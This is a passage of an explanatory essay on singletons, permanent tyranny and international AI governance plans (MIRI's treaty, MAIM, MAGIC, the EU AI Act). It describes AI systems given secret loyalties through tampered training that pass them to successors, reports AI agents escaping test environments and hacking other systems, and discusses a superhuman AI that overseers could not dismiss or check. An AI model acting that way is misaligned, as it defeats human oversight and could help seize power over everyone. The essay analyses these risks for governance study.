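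Succession was therefore the weak point, because potential leaders lost faith in the system when they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it would stop learning from other countries and might fall so far behind that freer countries could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to look at and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century, so a permanent tyranny does not require a singleton.

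He expected better surveillance to make little difference, because police states could already suppress ordinary dissidents. He worried more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics within the ruling party, genetic selection might produce obedient citizens, and life extension might keep a dictator in office forever.

North Korea fits only part of this account. In 2011 it passed power to a third generation of the Kim family, even though South Korea, a prosperous democracy, is just across the border. Foreign examples may therefore be a weaker check on tyranny than Caplan and Bostrom supposed, although North Korea also has nuclear weapons and Chinese support to protect it. Caplan shows that a world tyranny would lose its external enemies, but rival heirs and rebellious provinces could still destroy it. The Han dynasty had no equal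 within easy reach, but it broke up because its generals fought one another.

### Caplan's numbers

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He gave an overall estimate and four that depend on what happens first.

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
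| The same screening becomes cheap, under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan plainly regarded political unification as the main danger. But his overall estimate of 5 percent implies at most about a 20 percent chance of ending up with one country, which doesn't fit his statement in the same chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than an even chance, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5 percent. He admitted that the numbers involved guesswork and said they were meant to clarify the debate.

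Other estimates are lower or vaguer. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who recommended Caplan's chapter on The Volokh Conspiracy, guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1 percent in a highly simplified calculation, and adds that the organization's staff know of nobody who works only on this problem. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the risk.

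He concluded with a reply to the argument that only a single authority can solve certain problems. He warned that people who want the world to unite against a catastrophe should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat." He accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be worth taking if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he thought that people had often exaggerated such dangers, and that totalitarian movements had grown out of the exaggeration.

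Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger would come later, when no free country remained outside it. He thought it highly implausible that anyone could conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, because modern communications would spread the discovery too quickly. His 5 percent estimate therefore includes very little of the risk that later writers on AI feared most.

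### How AI could make values permanent

Caplan's world state would still have to find loyal people in every generation, but an AI could hold power indefinitely. This possibility is central to discussions of lock-in, in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. The forum post *What is lock-in?* traces the idea from Bostrom's singleton to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

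One of MacAskill's examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought competed until the Qin state conquered its rivals in 221 BC and tried to suppress most of the schools. The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years later. The Han dynasty then gradually made the official doctrine Confucianism, which kept much of its influence for around two thousand years, though later scholars and officials reinterpreted it many times.

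For a long time, little published work supported the case for a more complete lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called the idea one of the weakest parts of his essay series and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who then helped write a much fuller argument, *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). *AGI and lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would pursue those values for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years."

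A permanent tyranny would first have to preserve its founders' values. A written constitution is short and ambiguous, and the people who interpret it die and are replaced by people who think differently. Software can be copied exactly, with error correction to repair any damage. The founders could store an AI that understood what they wanted, or even emulations of their own brains, to be consulted when unforeseen questions arose.

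AI systems would then enforce them, doing the work of officials, police and soldiers. The institution could regularly compare each system with a stored original and reset any whose values had drifted. This would solve Caplan's problem of succession, because every successor would be the same mind.

To survive disasters, the institution would keep copies in many places. A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose there are ten sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of destruction per century, and that the others rebuild any site that is lost. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is

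0.01^10 = 10^−20

Over a million years the total risk would be only about 10^−16, while a single site with the same 1 percent risk would almost certainly be gone.

But the sites would share software, designs and orders. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that a common flaw destroys them all, the institution has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, and almost none of lasting ten million. Extra copies would not improve these odds. Finnveden and colleagues make a strong case that data can survive for a very long time, but it is much harder to be confident that a complicated institution has no shared weakness.

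Interpretation is also doubtful, because an exact copy of a mind from 2100 may not understand the world of the year 1,000,000. If the institution lets the mind learn, its values may change. If the institution resets the mind to prevent this, somebody has to explain the present to it again each time, and whoever does so can influence its answer.

The argument also depends on solving alignment, since an AI that only appears to share its founders' values would preserve the wrong ones. And the institution must be strong enough from the start to defeat every challenger, which could happen through conquest or by agreement among the leading powers.

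Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone will attempt it. Most founders would presumably want to be able to change their minds later. Lock-in also need not be tyrannical, since people could use it to make a ban on slavery permanent. But a tyrant with this technology would have less reason than earlier tyrants to fear death, disloyal heirs or his own officials.

### Taking power without followers

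People who seize power have always needed help from others who could refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the protection these refusals provide, because a leader would no longer have to persuade soldiers, officials and engineers if machines could do their work.

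Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, with no duty to the law. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, for example by tampering with their training. These systems would behave normally until it was time to act, and if they helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people inside an AI company or government might have sole access to a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

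A coup could then take several forms. A head of state or general might order a largely automated army to seize power, or someone with secret control of its systems might do so. A company or government agency might use AI and robots to build its own military force. An elected leader might move more slowly, using AI to weaken the courts, watch opponents and replace uncooperative civil servants. Only the company or agency building its own force would have to outbuild an existing army. In the other cases, a would-be dictator could use the power that a state already has, so he would need a much smaller technological lead than in the older stories about conquering the world.

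This also weakens Caplan's reply to Bostrom. A discovery may spread to other countries within months, but that does not help the citizens of a country whose leader has already used it against them. To create a singleton, the leader would still have to overcome the other countries, but he might start with a considerable advantage if he ruled the one with the most advanced AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that governments ban AI systems that are loyal to an individual official. They also recommend that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that developers protect training from tampering by their own staff, including senior executives. In their view, several institutions should have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself, and armies should obtain AI from more than one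 supplier, since a single hidden flaw could otherwise affect every weapon.

These precautions are sensible, but two are hard to carry out. An AI trained to obey the law offers little protection against a leader who changes the law first. Auditors may also fail to find a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. One political advantage of the recommendations is that rivals can agree to them while nobody knows who would be able to seize power. Once one group is clearly ahead, it will have more to lose by agreeing.

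### The fear of a dictatorship at OpenAI

The fear of a single ruler had already influenced OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it might be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Musk complained in 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, though DeepMind's leaders would probably have rejected that description.

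Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 they agreed that it needed a company able to raise billions of dollars, but they disagreed about who should control that company. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that Musk wanted to be chief executive and to "unequivocally have initial control". He said his control would soon diminish, and proposed a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

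On 20 September, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that this structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board the following February and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

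OpenAI selected these emails for publication during a lawsuit with Musk, and fear of dictatorship is a more flattering reason for a quarrel than a dispute over shares. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote them privately, years before the lawsuit, and admitted that the prospect of money had affected their judgement. The emails are therefore good evidence that the fear helped to decide who would control OpenAI. Fear of one dominant laboratory had also helped to create OpenAI, whose founders then fell out and produced a third laboratory, so it did not make the race any calmer.

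Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. Musk was right that employees have great power if they leave together, although here they used it to restore a leader the board had removed. They had this power because OpenAI could not operate without them, and they would lose it if AI could do their jobs.

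### Losing control without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might also lose control of their future without any coup or dictator. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on their ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human beings, even if no AI is trying to seize power.

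In some oil-rich states, the government gets most of its money from oil, so it depends less on its citizens' work and taxes and can more easily ignore what they want. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments get most of their revenue from AI companies. The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies run mainly by AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and AI-made culture could lead people to see the changes as natural or desirable. Each company or country might see the danger and still go ahead, because it would lose to its rivals if it alone kept people in charge.

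This argument weakens the case for relying on a balance of power. A world with many competing AIs and governments could avoid having a single ruler and still leave ordinary people with no influence. This outcome resembles Bostrom's fear that evolution might eliminate what people value, and the obvious remedy is also similar. Every major competitor would have to follow certain rules, and somebody would have to enforce them. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to coordinate the use of power, even though the danger of coups is a reason to spread it widely.

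The main reason for doubt is that if each person had an AI that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them about the process and help them organise against it. Shareholders might also keep control of AI companies, but most people own few shares, so this could produce an oligarchy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that alignment with individual users is not enough, because those users still have to compete inside institutions that reward speed. They are probably right if the competition is severe. But people have restrained profitable practices before, including child labour, so the outcome is not inevitable.

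### Could anyone hold a superhuman ruler to account?

A singleton might avoid both dangers if people could control it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) argues that controlling a superhuman machine would be unusually hard, because theories of government assume that rulers and citizens have roughly the same kind of mind. He tests this assumption on a fairly modest proposal, in which an AI has authority over one limited matter, such as checking compliance with a treaty. People could override the AI, and its mandate would expire unless they renewed it. Rost also assumes that the AI is honestly trying to do its job.

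Rost compares it with a central bank, which voters do not run and mostly do not understand. The bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its head has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace the head when the term ends. If the minutes are obscure, the other two checks still work. All three, however, depend on overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing well. Legislators can judge this with economists' help, but they could not judge an AI whose reasoning was far beyond them. Rost concludes that for such an AI the checks would fail together.

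Better tools for inspecting AI systems would solve only part of the problem. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. Experts could have understood the program if they had been allowed to see it, but people might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if they could see every step.

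Citizens could instead judge the machine by its results, as most patients judge their doctors. This is the most promising answer that Rost considers, but he objects that the machine would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and that it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. He may be too pessimistic about the more obvious results. Even without a theory of government, people would notice that they were hungry, that their relatives had disappeared or that they could no longer leave. A slow change in their own values would be much harder to notice.

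The right to dismiss a ruler is also useful only if the ruler is willing to leave or can be forced out. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military emergency. He dealt with it and resigned after sixteen days, though his term allowed him six months. He lived among people whose opinion mattered to him and who might have punished him if he had stayed. A superhuman machine would accept dismissal only if its designers had succeeded in making it willing or had found a restraint it could not escape. No one has yet shown how to do either for a machine that capable.

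Even a benevolent AI would fail one of Rost's tests, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Bostrom's definition seems to require such a power, because a singleton can prevent every internal threat to its supremacy. A democratic world republic could avoid this problem, since voters could remove its officials while the constitution stayed secure. But if the AI itself is the highest authority, nobody can vote it out without ending the singleton.

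Citizens might use other AIs to check the ruling one. Rost acknowledges that several superintelligences with different goals could help, but he leaves the question to others. The AIs doing the checking would have to be independent, but a machine with effective control over computers everywhere could alter or replace them at any time.

### Variety inside a singleton

Bostrom wanted a good singleton to maintain a variety of societies, and that variety could restore several of the pressures he feared losing. If people could move between regions, bad local governments would lose residents, and people in a badly run region could see that life was better elsewhere. The United States already works somewhat like this, since people who dislike the laws of one state can move to another.

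However, regional variety inside a singleton would protect people from their regional government but not from the central one, just as Americans cannot escape federal law by moving from Ohio to Texas. The central government could also abolish the variety, and if it became tyrannical, it would have good reason to start with the regions that made it look bad.

The regions could protect themselves better if they kept enough armed force, or enough independent AI, to defeat the centre together, but the centre would then no longer be a singleton. Such a federation may well be safer. However, regions strong enough to resist a tyrant could also fight one another, which is part of the danger that a singleton is supposed to remove.

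A singleton could also limit the reach of a later tyranny on Earth by letting some colonists travel so far that they and Earth could never affect each other again. Civilisation's future would then not depend on a single authority, though this would not protect the people who stayed behind.

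## Treaties, joint projects and deterrence as modern versions

Since 2023, researchers, companies and campaigners have published a growing number of plans for controlling advanced AI across borders. Few of them use the word "singleton", and most of the people behind them would probably deny wanting one. But some of the plans would create a body able to stop any large AI project on Earth, which would be a considerable step toward the two powers in Bostrom's definition, secure supremacy and effective control.

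A body that governs only AI controls rather little today. It would control much more if farms, factories and armies came to depend on AI, so a plan that now falls well short of the second power could come closer to it even if its text stayed the same.

### What a regulator can already do

The European Union has one of the strongest AI regulators. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations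 (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run.

These powers are limited because the Act exempts military systems and AI that exists only for research. In autumn 2026 the Commission reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers thought the research exemption covered such testing. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

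The Commission has neither of a singleton's powers. Member states can leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020, and the Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas if the company never offers it to Europeans.

### Inspection on the nuclear model

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need an international inspectorate for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, undergo audits and safety tests, and accept limits on how widely it released its AI. Smaller projects would be exempt, and individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI is allowed to say.

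Altman and his colleagues rejected a ban because they thought that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they fairly described the problem that supporters of a ban have to solve.

The real IAEA is weaker than the body they described. A board of 35 governments runs it, and its inspectors check the nuclear material that countries declare and look for signs of hidden material. If the board finds a violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most countries to accept inspections, but a state can leave it on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency with the same powers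 could report a dangerous project but would have no authority to stop it.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes five phases leading to such an agency. Governments would first test leading models, then develop the existing network of national AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards at international AI summits, monitor whether developers followed them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would limit the spread of the most advanced chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and proposed a conditional treaty of their own. It would let a network of safety institutes pause a project if its risks were unacceptable, a power the IAEA lacks.

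Bayer (2025) objects that the comparison with the IAEA is only partly valid, because AI development is decentralised and moves fast. Inspectors can look for uranium and large enrichment plants, but anyone can copy a finished model onto a disk. The usual reply is that the hardware is much easier to find than the software. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would therefore have something to inspect, but counting chips would show them only how big a project is, and they would still need a way to judge whether its AI was safe.

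Bayer proposes an enforceable body with a very narrow mandate. ICT4Peace (2026) similarly argues that current efforts are weak because they try to govern "AI" as a whole, and it proposes coordination only at the few points where national systems conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected many overlapping institutions, some open to every state and others limited to like-minded ones, with a mix of binding and voluntary rules. If that forecast is right, AI governance will resemble today's patchwork of trade and environmental bodies more than a world authority.

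### A twenty-year ban

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. ControlAI wanted countries to coordinate the ban themselves instead of having one power impose it on the rest.

Countries would first pass their own laws banning AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its environment, and requiring licences for models above a certain size. National regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. International institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD, would come next, to keep rivalry between states from undoing the ban. Once the ban was stable, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

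Readers of the plan's summary on a web forum thought parts of the ban were too broad. The authors replied that the rule against AI improving AI applied only to systems "found via mathematical optimization" and would not affect most ordinary software. One reader answered that this description covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Another thought regulators watching large data centres would miss improvements in algorithms, which can make small computers more dangerous.

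The plan also relies on regulators who are independent of politicians, and China's political system has little room for those. But China's nuclear regulators, who sit inside Party-led ministries, have the necessary expertise and work with IAEA inspectors. A treaty could therefore require competence and openness to inspection rather than independence.

ControlAI has since concentrated on national lawmakers. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* lists measures that a single country could adopt immediately, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. The group has also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

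### A treaty between two powers

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit others. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could tighten the rules alone, but only for thirty days.

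The draft limits AI by the amount of computation used in training. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anything above 10^24 would be illegal, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

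To enforce this, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip in them. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP, so it would need about 100 weeks, or nearly two years, to reach the illegal level.

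That margin would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. An AI that now takes 10^24 FLOP would then take

10^24 / 3^t

after t years, which drops to 10^22 in a little over four years. A legal, unmonitored cluster could then train in a week what is now forbidden. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though they put the number of people with basic AI skills in the millions.

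A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that had not signed. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, stop once the threat was over, and not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would agree not to retaliate. The treaty would do what some researchers once hoped a single AI would do in a pivotal act. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

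The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work, among other conditions. They think this could take decades. A country could withdraw earlier on 12 months' notice, but the other members could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

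### How close the treaty comes to a singleton

The draft works very differently for its two leading members than for everyone else. Surprise inspections require the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the rules or bombed somebody without good reason. Each would rely on its own spies to watch the other, and if one withdrew, it is hard to see who would take away its chips. The council would not be a singleton, because it could not prevent a challenge from either country.

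Other countries would have much less protection. They could suggest amendments, but changes would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them. Countries that refused to sign could face sanctions or air strikes. For them, the council would be something like a joint government of AI, although it would not control their taxes or borders.

The most serious objection to the treaty is that nobody could safely enforce it against a nuclear power. If China discovered a secret American project, it could appeal to a council on which the United States has a veto, or it could attack American data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill their own citizens too. They also expect a determined intelligence service to notice any project with many researchers and chips. This is a good reply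 if both governments share MIRI's view of the danger. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat, and only the threat of attack would restrain it.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised data centres and lists of researchers to oppress people. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. However, they also think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment. If they are right, a company is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence than to rule the world with it. This weakens the comparison with private tyranny, so the case for the treaty rests mostly on preventing extinction.

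MIRI acknowledges that neither government is worried enough to sign the treaty, and suggests approaching it in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Officials would then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other about major training runs. After that, the two countries could test verification methods together and start negotiating limits.

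### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules, after which new systems would need federal approval. The department would monitor leading models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

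The first part of the definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, which requires an intellect far beyond human performance. A November 2026 article in Reason makes this complaint in its headline, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Sanders and Casar could answer that a law needs to apply before a machine becomes too powerful to stop, but a court would still have to decide which existing products the law covered.

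A ban in one country also leaves the others free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would commit the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the sponsors' summary includes no provision for using force. A later Congress could repeal it like any ordinary law, so it is no closer to a singleton than the EU's Act, though its penalties are far harsher.

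*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act at about the same time. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech.

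Prohibition has some support outside Congress. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement on superintelligence organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

### One laboratory for the world

A ban that ends when AI is safe enough raises the question of who may then build it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) answered this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by proposing a single secure laboratory that its member states would fund and control together. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and members would share the benefits. Everyone else could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

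*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the same idea and presented a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests several levels of control. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and developers of riskier systems would need licences. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. A council would make the main political decisions, a separate agency would monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes.

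MAGIC comes closer to a singleton than any other proposal discussed here. If advanced AI were as powerful as MAGIC's designers feared, the consortium would own the most powerful technology in existence, and nobody could legally compete with it. Its member states would start out in charge but might find it very difficult to take back control from a laboratory with AI far better than theirs. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss how countries would enforce the moratorium or whether it was politically feasible, and they set no date for the consortium to dissolve.

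The exemption has another problem. The reason for limiting computation is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and making a laboratory international does not change this. Supporters can reply that a laboratory with no competitors has time to be careful and can stop when a test goes badly, whereas a company that stops may lose to one that does not. This advantage is real and fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps only if the member states are patient too. A government that has paid billions for a cure for ageing or a better air defence system may not be.

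### CERN and Intelsat

Many supporters of joint projects prefer to cite CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in The New York Times in 2017. Each of CERN's member states has one vote on its council and contributes according to its income. CERN does no military work and makes its results public. It cannot stop anyone else from studying particles, and its members can leave, so a CERN for AI on these terms would be far from a singleton.

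An open joint project modelled on CERN might also be dangerous, because publishing the methods for building AGI would make them available to everybody. The project could keep its most powerful work secret, but it would then lose the openness that makes CERN attractive. It could also limit itself to safety research and useful narrow AI, which would be worthwhile but would not affect the race between companies.

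MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) argue in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, published by Forethought, that AGI will be mainly a commercial technology, so a commercial project is a better precedent than a scientific one. Their example is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to build a global system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system, shared its revenue and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, and a later agreement capped any member's share at 40 percent. MacAskill and Hadshar think both the United States and its allies did better this way than they would have if the United States had acted alone.

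Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes share a strategically important technology, and how such a project can lose its central position. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's members had agreed to consult before starting international satellite systems that might harm it, but in 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American systems were in the national interest. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

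The partners in the satellite project had little to fear from one another, because a communications satellite does not help its owner conquer anyone. In an AGI project, the leading member might use the shared technology to make its partners unnecessary. The partners would have some influence at first, since the Netherlands and Taiwan supply machines and chips that an American project would need. They would have to turn that influence into real control, for example over the data centres, before the AGI was finished.

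A joint project's membership matters as much as its voting rules. Belfield's plan includes a project led by the United States and limited to its allies. This is more realistic than a laboratory for the whole world, but it resembles Drexler's alliance of democracies, and China would have the same reasons to fear it that the Soviet Union would have had to fear Drexler's alliance. If the project gained a decisive lead, its members could become a singleton without having signed any agreement to form one.

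### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on that fear. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A country that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI can sabotage the project, through anything from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are fairly easy targets.

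MAIM has no central authority. Each country decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, finds out by spying, and punishes the offender. The arrangement has no end date and lasts only as long as countries can disable each other's projects. It is meant to stop anyone from acquiring a singleton's first power. Hendrycks and colleagues combine it with cooperation against terrorists, such as tracking where chips go to keep them away from rogue groups.

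The main weakness of deterrence is that a country has to recognise a bid for dominance in time. A data centre designing new medicines may look much like one training a superintelligence. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 100 large projects, five of which are real bids for dominance, and they correctly identify 90 percent of the real bids but also mistake 10 percent of the harmless projects for bids. On average, they will raise alarms over 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false. A country that acts on every alarm will often attack a nuclear power over a harmless project, but waiting for better evidence may let a real bid succeed.

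*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that countries tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, let rivals see more of what happens in their data centres, and build the centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Openness would reduce false alarms considerably, but rivals would have to agree on what to show and how to check it, which would mean negotiating much of an inspection treaty. MIRI's draft includes the same threats of sabotage but adds an agreed limit and a procedure for complaints. These additions give a worried government more to do before it attacks, although MAIM has the advantage of needing no signed agreement.

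*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines deterrence with central control. One international organisation would control the computing power for AI development, but the organisation and every participating country could each monitor dangerous AI projects anywhere and halt them. The members could also disable the organisation, which addresses the fear of a permanent tyranny and means the organisation would not be a singleton. However, any member could stop a harmless project, or threaten to do so, to get its way on another issue.

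### Shares in the companies

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes governing AGI through existing institutions rather than a world authority. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, most likely the United States, and investors from anywhere could buy shares. Directors would run the companies and answer to shareholders, and the host government would set safety rules and punish violations through its courts. The model does not itself ban any kind of AI or give anyone a monopoly. It would last as long as the companies and their legal framework did.

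Bostrom hopes that wide ownership would make the race less hostile. If Chinese or Brazilian pension funds owned part of an American AI company, their countries would gain from its success and have less reason to sabotage it, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model.

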